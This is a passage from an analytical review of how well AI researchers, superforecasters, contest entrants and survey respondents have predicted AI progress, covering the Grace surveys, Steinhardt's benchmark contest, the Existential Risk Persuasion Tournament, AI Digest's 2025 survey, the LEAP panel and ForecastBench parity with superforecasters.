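The researchers' errors about the order of milestones are harder to excuse. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to master tasks and the order in which it did. The milestone they expected first was beating the best *Angry Birds* players, which AI still hadn't done when he graded the survey.

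Six more years of evidence didn't obviously improve the researchers' forecasts. For eight of the nine milestones that AI had met, the 2016 median date was closer to the truth than the 2022 one. Choosing milestones that came early favours the survey with the earlier dates, so this isn't a fair comparison. But it still raises the question of why so many of the dates had moved later during a period of rapid progress.

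Alexander bases his explanation on Platt's law, a joke that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away. He suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give much the same number whenever they are asked. The surveys were six years apart, so every forecast date would have moved six years later if everyone did this, and not at all if everyone stuck to a fixed date. The median move was three years, about halfway between. On this account, the 2016 forecasts did well partly because tasks that sounded moderately hard happened to be five to ten years away then.

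Platt's law doesn't explain all the answers, because researchers had clearly changed their minds about mathematics. The median date for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal moved from 2066 to 2037, and the median date for matching the best competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition moved from 2051 to 2027.

### The date for high-level machine intelligence

The 2023 survey went to authors from six venues instead of two, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,778 responses. Grace ran the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) gives the fourth survey's median date for HLMI as 2042.

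| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Sarma and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 survey, a difference too small to matter here.

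In the first six years, the date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. Both dates then moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so the obvious explanation is that they surprised researchers. The wider range of venues may also have contributed.

Nobody can score these dates yet, and the changes between surveys are only weak evidence of bad forecasting unless the researchers could have predicted their direction. The HLMI date has moved earlier in every new survey, but three changes, the first of them tiny, are too few to establish a pattern.

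The two questions also still get different answers. In the latest survey, the forecast was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, so either year could be quoted as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to replace human labour. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the 56-year difference is so large.

The 2042 figure was also about 21 months old when it appeared, so it can't reflect how researchers reacted to any system released in 2025 or 2026.

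### Who answers, and how they reach an answer

The surveys' response rate has fallen by half since 2016. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI's risks may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this in 2016 by leaving the subject out of the invitation. They also compared the respondents with 399 people who hadn't replied and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. That makes a large bias from those characteristics unlikely, but doesn't rule out bias from people's opinions about AI.

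Other biases could push the dates either way. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But the survey's organisers think the latest sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where Grace finds her respondents.

It is also doubtful that many respondents extrapolated a trend. Those asked for a year gave different forecasts from those asked for a probability, whereas answers read off a single curve would have agreed. A 12-minute survey also leaves little time for fitting curves. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10% said it had been slower. The median career was six years, so these were impressions of a very short trend.

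The surveys therefore test researchers' quick impressions, and the errors are neither evidence against trend extrapolation nor good evidence for it. Grace and colleagues mention regular trends in computer vision and game playing that experts could have used. But for milestones such as folding laundry or giving good answers to questions with no definite answer, it's hard to see what measurements anyone could have extrapolated from in 2016.

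A median also describes the typical researcher, who may know little about the most advanced systems. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Respondents' citation counts and seniority made no clear difference to their HLMI dates, but neither shows whether someone has seen unreleased results. OpenAI's staff, for example, had reason to expect Codex long before outsiders did.

Suppose a tenth of respondents know that an unreleased model can already do some task. They put the chance of a model doing it within a year at 95%, and everyone else puts it at 10%. The average is 18.5%, which would suggest that researchers think it unlikely and would hide the informed forecasts in the individual responses.

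Some evidence suggests that people at AI companies expect faster progress than other experts do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI could cause explosive growth by automating its own development. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a newer survey, expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

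Company researchers aren't necessarily better forecasters. They see results earlier, but they may have joined because they already expected rapid progress, and company heads have an interest in predicting it. Finding out which group forecasts better would require scoring both on the same dated questions, but Alexander graded Grace's respondents only as a whole.

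## Forecasting contests begun in 2021 and 2022

Grace's respondents spent about 12 minutes on a questionnaire and gained nothing by being right. Contests can provide better evidence, because entrants compete for prizes and the organisers fix the dates and rules in advance. Two contests collected forecasts about AI shortly before ChatGPT came out. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, opened the first in August 2021. The second, a much larger tournament on threats to humanity, ran in 2022 and asked specialists and experienced forecasters the same questions.

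### Steinhardt's four benchmarks

Steinhardt asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. His research group had helped to make two of them: MATH, which consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, the set of exam questions in 57 subjects on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The other two tested computer vision.

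He recruited entrants through Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four years, with more money for the later dates. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for the contest. Entrants gave a probability distribution for each score.

| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
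|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something V2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures that someone has altered to mislead it | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

When the contest opened, the best scores were 6.9% on MATH and 44% on MMLU. The forecasters expected progress on both, but far less than occurred. Planned Obsolescence reports that they thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. The MMLU result was also far into the upper tail of their forecast distribution, while both vision results were within the range they had considered plausible.

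The forecasters overestimated progress only on the altered pictures, which test whether a system can resist deliberate attempts to fool it. Some readers saw this as a sign that AI's capabilities were improving faster than its safety. It is very little evidence for that, because it comes from one benchmark and the result was within the forecasters' range.

Steinhardt would have done worse than the forecasters on MATH. In 2021 he was surprised that they expected a score of 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. These recollections suggest that typical researchers would have missed by more than the forecasters did, but none of the researchers had recorded a forecast that anyone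 could score.

### Whether the contest's format caused the errors

Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution an entrant could give, which made some forecasters look more confident than they were. Eli Lifland, an entrant with a good forecasting record, estimated a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% range. He was about 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a looser limit.

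A separate forecast had no such limit. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave AI about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3% by then, and it reached that score in 2022.

### Minerva and the trend in model size

In the paper that introduced MATH, Dan Hendrycks, then Steinhardt's student, and his co-authors extrapolated from tests of models of different sizes. Accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size", and they concluded that if this trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms rather than just larger models. Computer science students tested for comparison scored between 40% and 90%, though they had only an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

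Less than 18 months later, Minerva, a language model from Google, scored 50.3%. Google had trained it further on about 26 billion tokens of text related to mathematics. Minerva wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer, and Google's researchers had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 results that forecasters could look up in 2021 used neither technique.

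The MATH paper extrapolated what would happen if researchers only made models larger, so Minerva didn't refute it. The paper didn't predict when someone would find better methods. Forecasters had to judge that themselves, and the contest's entrants in effect assumed it was years away. As with the scaling of Codex and Chinchilla, the trend in size predicted the next score poorly because developers changed more than the size.

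Scores so close to zero are also a poor guide to how fast a benchmark will improve. One reader of the contest results suggested looking instead at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after their release. On LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This would have been a much better precedent for MATH than the slow trend in model size. But the reader chose LAMBADA after seeing the result, and a fair forecast would have needed a collection of benchmarks, including those on which progress had stalled.

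Google published Minerva on 29 June 2022, one day before the contest's deadline. The Minerva paper gives the previous published record as about 7% and mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline two days earlier, the entrants' mathematics forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

But the lucky timing affects only the first year's grade. The same entrants had forecast 52% for June 2025, and Minerva almost reached that three years early. Scoring forecasts at a fixed annual deadline is noisy when a benchmark's record can stay the same for over a year and then rise by 43 points in a day.

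### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He explained in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, published in July 2022, that his research group spent one meeting reviewing the background and brainstorming the main considerations before he settled on a distribution.

Both results landed near the middle of Steinhardt's distributions. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile, and the best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th. The Metaculus community made similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again put far too little probability on the MMLU result, despite having an extra month. Sarma and colleagues likewise rank Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated, and Hypermind's forecasters as having underestimated progress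 most.

For MATH, Steinhardt looked at overall trends and listed specific ways the score might rise, such as larger models, more training on mathematical text and better use of written reasoning. He could easily imagine these improvements adding a total of 14 points. The actual gain was 19 points, and his median forecast was even higher, so he must have allowed for more than the improvements he listed.

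His reasons were partly right. The new record-holder was a version of GPT-4, which was probably larger and better trained than Minerva, as he had expected. But he had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text, which also raises scores. He also had not considered that the next system might have less specialised training than the last. OpenAI trained its model further on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, far fewer than Google had used for Minerva. Nearly all the improvements on his list happened, although he had expected only some of them. He judged his reasoning "good but not great", and on MATH some of his errors seem to have cancelled out.

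On MMLU he correctly predicted that the gain would come from better general-purpose language models rather than from work aimed at the benchmark. He had also noticed in July that Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% for a year ahead was implausibly low. Someone could already get 74.2% by combining two existing models, using Minerva for the scientific subjects it was better at and Chinchilla for the rest.

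The contest's rules also affected the MATH result. OpenAI had found a better way to choose among a model's attempts, which added about ten points, but the method used training data that the rules excluded. If this result had counted, the record would have been almost 80%, and Steinhardt's forecast would probably have looked too low. In August 2023 researchers reported a score of 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool for running code. This would also have broken the rules, because the human test-takers had no calculators.

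Nobody appears to have recorded a trend forecast for these questions in 2022, but the published scores are enough for a rough hindcast:

| Rule applied in July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 68% |
| Straight line from the benchmark's release | About 80% | About 81% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | About 85% | About 79% |
| **Actual best score** | **69.6%** | **86.4%** |

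Either curve is more accurate than "no change" on both benchmarks, and on MMLU either would have been much more accurate than Hypermind's median. The MATH row depends heavily on when the series begins. The table starts in January 2021, when the benchmark came out. Starting in August 2021, when the contest opened, would leave the first score at 7% but raise the straight-line forecast for 2023 to about 98%. Steinhardt avoided this problem by judging what could plausibly improve the score, and he used trends to inform that judgement.

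Two forecasts are too few to show that he had become a good forecaster. His success, and that of other experts who registered forecasts that year, may also be due to selection, since experts who volunteer a forecast may know more than their colleagues. Steinhardt suggests that effort mattered too. In 2021 he based his low opinion of researchers' foresight on hallway conversations, whereas in 2022 they wrote down probabilities and had some money at stake.

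Private information may also have given some forecasters an advantage. One participant in both contests declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Other insiders may have used what they knew, or may not have entered.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The questions ranged from benchmark scores in 2024 to the chance of human extinction by 2100.

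*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, designed to reward participants for persuasive explanations as well as accurate forecasts. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains. Superforecasters and experts also tried to persuade each other where they disagreed.

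The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people, so for some questions they rewarded participants for accurately predicting their peers' forecasts. This gives people a reason to think carefully about a distant event, but it can also reward them for predicting a shared mistake.

Minerva came out shortly before the first-stage deadline, and many superforecasters seem to have missed it. Their initial forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, less than five points above the score that Google had just published. They had raised their forecasts by October. One participant cited the first results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The AI experts didn't make the same mistake in the first stage, perhaps only because they had heard of Minerva in time.

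### How the two groups did on AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four AI outcomes. One was on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts, and another was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the Olympiad in July 2025.

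| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

For the benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one. Well-calibrated forecasts would average about 50%, so the experts' 24.6% is too low, but the error is smaller than if they had given 25% to four events that were certain to happen. The four outcomes also aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models raised all of them.

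The Olympiad was the clearest surprise. The superforecasters gave a gold medal by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. On a yes-or-no question, those forecasts would have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. Few people elsewhere took Minerva as a sign that a medal was near, either. In the summer of 2022, a reader of Steinhardt's results noticed that Metaculus' expected date for a medal had hardly moved.

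The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but this isn't necessarily because they understood AI better. People who work on a technology may generally expect it to improve quickly, which would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow. Experts in climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and this made their forecasts worse. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

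Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Practice and expertise therefore both seem to help with forecasting in general, but superforecasters' accuracy in geopolitics did not carry over to AI benchmarks.

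The correlations between XPT participants' scores on the resolved short-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The scores therefore don't yet support either those who dismiss the risk from AI or those who fear it.

### Forecasts of spending on training

The participants' forecasts of AI spending were even further from the trends than their forecasts of benchmark scores. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. In 2023, Cotra expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

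*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures with those that Epoch AI used in a model of AI progress, which extrapolated past growth:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current spending on the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |

Over eight years, the superforecasters' growth rates would multiply spending by about 1.6 to 2.3, while Epoch AI's would multiply it by 10 to 180.

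Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI used research that wasn't available when the tournament closed in October 2022. The "experts" in this comparison also include specialists in other fields, because too few AI experts answered these questions to report separately. Persuasion doesn't seem to have helped. The experts' initial forecasts for the cost of the 2030 run were much higher than the superforecasters' and closer to the trend. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts, moving away from the trend, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

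### The comparison with simple rules

The XPT also compared its participants with two algorithms, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but no such evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

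This resembles Tetlock's result for political experts, probably for similar reasons. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that assigns zero probability to a nuclear attack gets a perfect Brier score every year until one happens, while a forecaster who sensibly gives it 1% scores very slightly worse in those years and better only in the year of the attack. For slow-moving quantities, such as the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air, a person who expects a breakthrough can easily lose to a rule that assumes no breakthrough.

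The overall result for "no change" clearly doesn't carry over to the AI benchmarks MATH and MMLU. On MATH, the experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. They gave the actual outcome a 21.4% chance, so it was probably between those two figures. If so, their median missed by less than 15 points, while a "no change" forecast of 50.3%, Minerva's score, missed by at least 29.7. In Steinhardt's contest, too, the entrants' central forecasts for June 2022 were far too low but still closer than "no change" on both benchmarks.

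It is harder to say whether participants or trend extrapolation would have predicted AI progress more accurately. The Institute's summary gives only one comparison, covering all subjects, and doesn't explain how the trend rule was constructed. That matters a great deal for AI. A straight line through the MATH scores of 2021 and 2022 passes 100% before the middle of 2024, while an S-curve through the same points reaches about 97%. A line fitted to scores from before Minerva would have been almost flat. Depending on the rule and the exact final score, trend extrapolation would do better than the experts' median, worse or about as well.

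The XPT therefore suggests that trend extrapolation is hard for individual forecasters to beat across many subjects. It doesn't show that extrapolation beats them on AI. Testing that would require separate scores for the AI questions and a trend rule fixed before the results were known.

### Whether MATH and MMLU were typical

The most widely quoted errors in both contests concern the same two benchmarks, so they may exaggerate how much forecasters underestimate AI in general. Open Philanthropy analysed a broader contest, the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, after 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. It found no overall bias towards expecting too much or too little progress. In a statistical test, the results did not differ significantly from an even spread across the forecasters' percentiles.

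An even spread overall can hide large errors on particular questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* notes that when the forecasters expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. Had the forecasters been well calibrated, the first outcome would have been only a quarter as likely as the second. Some of their forecasts were much too optimistic, which might surprise people who remember only MATH and MMLU.

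In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, one forecaster argued against changing one's expectations too much because of two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, since an earlier analysis of Metaculus had found weak evidence that its community expected *more* AI progress than occurred. But the forecaster also thought these benchmarks were more relevant than the average Metaculus question about AI. That seems right for forecasting the abilities of language models, where the contests' entrants repeatedly expected too little progress. For robustness to altered images, however, predicting more progress would have made their forecast worse.

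## Forecasts made since 2025

By the end of 2024, forecasters had far better information than the entrants in Steinhardt's first contest. Public leaderboards listed the best scores on most well-known benchmarks, and the earlier underestimates on MATH and MMLU had become standard warnings against expecting slow progress. In March 2025, METR published its trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. If a lack of data had caused the earlier errors, forecasts should have improved from then on.

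### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, an online publication about AI, surveyed people on where AI would stand a year later. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the 421 respondents, most of whom had come across the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. They were volunteers with a strong interest in fast AI progress, and a few were accomplished forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who came third. Almost three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, twelve years earlier than the median in Grace's survey of December 2024.

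OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting values.

| Question | Value at the start | After o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
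| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | – | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the code the model starts from, and a score of 1 matches human experts. The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they scale up revenue from a recent period to a full year.

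The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores, and all five were more accurate than a forecast of no change, though the margin on SWE-bench Verified was narrow if o3's score is used as the baseline. Two of the results are less reliable than they look, because the RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems and OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

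Between 111 and 149 respondents per question also gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the 80% expected if respondents were well calibrated. The lowest share among the benchmarks was 70%, for Cybench. For revenue, the share was 58%.

This is a great improvement on 2021, when the MATH result fell far outside the range Hypermind's forecasters gave. The improvement probably isn't only due to optimists doing well in a year of fast progress. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, although the difference could easily be chance.

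The accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that AI is on course for human-level machine intelligence in 2030, the respondents' median date, though the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests this as a naive reading. People with later dates predicted the benchmarks just as well. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how far high scores are from human-level ability.

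### Who extrapolated

A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and the explanations don't divide neatly into accurate extrapolators and inaccurate guessers.

Epoch AI found that many of those who explained their Cybench forecasts wrote about how hard the benchmark was rather than extrapolating from its past scores. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test because such scores would attract scrutiny. This judgement about companies' motives made the forecasts too low.

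On SWE-bench Verified, extrapolation made the forecasts too high. Some respondents predicted a score near 90%, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of an S-curve. A cruder method, drawing a straight line through the first two SWE-bench scores (October 2023 and August 2024), would have been more accurate, giving 83% for December 2025. But a forecaster using that line would have had to ignore o3's much higher score, with no obvious reason to do so.

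Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had limited the SWE-bench result, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and at least one model had solved 87% of the problems at some point. OpenAI's later audit makes this explanation more likely, since it implies a maximum score of about 84%. The respondents may have predicted the trend correctly but assumed too high a maximum score.

FrontierMath shows how much a single data point can change a forecast. People who answered the survey before o3's result mostly guessed too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed slightly too high. The Epoch AI researcher who analysed the survey had overestimated by more. In May 2025 he expected the score to pass 50% easily and thought 75% a reasonable forecast, partly because of simulations that extrapolated from the few scores available. The starting score was also inflated. OpenAI's own test gave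 o3 24%, but Epoch AI, whose tests decided the final result, never got more than about 19% from the same model.

On RE-Bench, respondents whose forecasts fell near the middle tended to use past rates of improvement, but their answers varied with the scores they used. A few predicted scores above 1.82, which is roughly the highest score possible.

Extrapolation was least accurate for revenue. Many respondents multiplied the survey's starting value by two or three, the growth they had seen in earlier years. That value was out of date because its OpenAI figure came from August 2024. By December, the three companies' actual total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's value, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The old figure explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from faster growth, as revenue increased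 by a factor of 4.8 in one year.

Respondents had less to extrapolate from on the remaining questions, and did worse. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cyberattacks, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. The median respondent expected too little revenue and too much public alarm, so respondents didn't consistently underestimate AI's effects outside the benchmarks.

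### The questions for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has markets on some of the same questions. These markets show what bettors expected a few months after the survey closed.

| Question for the end of 2026 | Middle of the market | Forecast from the earlier trend | Latest known value |
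|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | About 174 (April) | About 171 | 167 (September) |
| Doubling time of METR's horizon | About 3.9 months (March) | About 3 months | About 3.6 months (November) |

The trend for the index starts at GPT-5's score and rises at Epoch AI's rate of 15 points a year. At that rate, the September score would rise to about 172 by the end of December. Bettors on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 28% chance to a final score between 170 and 175, so they were close to the trend but slightly above it.

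The trend in METR's time horizon, based on models since 2024, is a doubling every 89 days. Bettors in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* expected somewhat slower growth, and November's figure supports them so far. They gave only about a 5% chance to a doubling time above seven months, the long-run trend that METR had popularized a year earlier.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

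AI Digest's respondents followed AI trends closely, so their accuracy may be weak evidence of how well experts in general forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, now surveys a broader group. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and includes AI scientists, people from the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Institute puts the same questions to members of the public. It surveys the panel monthly and plans to continue for three years (*Introducing LEAP*), so it can eventually score the same people on many questions.

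The panel's most quoted error so far concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

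That is probably right, but one score on this benchmark is weak evidence. The problem set changes over time, and later models may score lower on newer problems, but the question will still resolve at 33% or more because it counts the best score. A reader also pointed out that the relevant set has only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time. Because many models take the test on changing sets of problems, the highest score depends partly on luck, and forecasters should have allowed for that.

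The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon allow a cleaner comparison with a trend. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked how long the 80% horizon would be at the end of the year and when it would reach eight hours. The longest 80% horizon at the time was 1.5 hours. The table combines the medians from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) with two exponential trends that start from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the day the survey opened.

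| Forecast | End of 2026 | Date for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.5 hours | September 2027 |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |

The experts' and superforecasters' predictions for the end of 2026 almost exactly matched the seven-month trend, whether or not they had calculated it. But METR's January update and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* had already given good reason to expect faster growth. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had shortened the project's estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

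The experts' longer-range forecast implies slower growth than even the slow trend. If the horizon grew from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, it would double only about once every three years. Medians from separate questions needn't be fully consistent, but a gap this large suggests that many experts either expected progress to slow sharply or didn't work out what one answer implied for the other.

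On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, almost reaching the experts' median forecast for the end of the year. By November, leading models reportedly had a 50% horizon of about a work week. If the 80% horizon was still four to six times shorter, it was roughly 7 to 10 hours, or two to three times that median, and may have passed the eight hours the experts expected in 2030. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then.

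The superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark two years earlier than the experts did, although they had been more sceptical about AI in the 2022 tournament. In LEAP's survey of late 2025, the experts still tended to predict more progress where the two groups disagreed. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's importance to society in 2040 by 0.39 levels on a ten-level scale, while the experts raised theirs by 0.20.

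Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders had expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Since progress was fast throughout the period, this ranking would favour whichever group was most optimistic. Todd's own figures, published in March 2025, were also too low, but they are more informative because they show what he thought a continuation of the trend would mean for the end of 2026.

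### A trend forecast about forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute used a trend line to predict when AI systems would match superforecasters at forecasting. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from data series (for example, whether an inflation measure will rise) and half from prediction platforms (for example, whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030). The questions are about future events, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

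*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) compared Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters scored 0.081. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131, and GPT-4.5, released almost two years later, scored 0.101. A straight line through the best model scores improves by 0.016 a year and reaches the superforecasters' level in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

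A straight line was a reasonable approximation over a year or two. It is the wrong curve in the long run, because five years after parity it would reach zero, the score of someone who is always certain and always right.

Forecasts based on judgement varied widely. The statistician Nate Silver expected parity to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. LEAP's panelists later forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the panelists' median forecasts as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds had added newer systems to the fitted line in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and again got November 2026.

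In July 2026 the Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, has several language models search for information and combines their forecasts. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%.

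Such a test can miss a difference if it has too few questions. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* claimed that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but Bastani and his co-authors still ranked the superforecasters first a couple of months later. The Institute's use of the word "likely" seems about right.

### Objections to the parity claim

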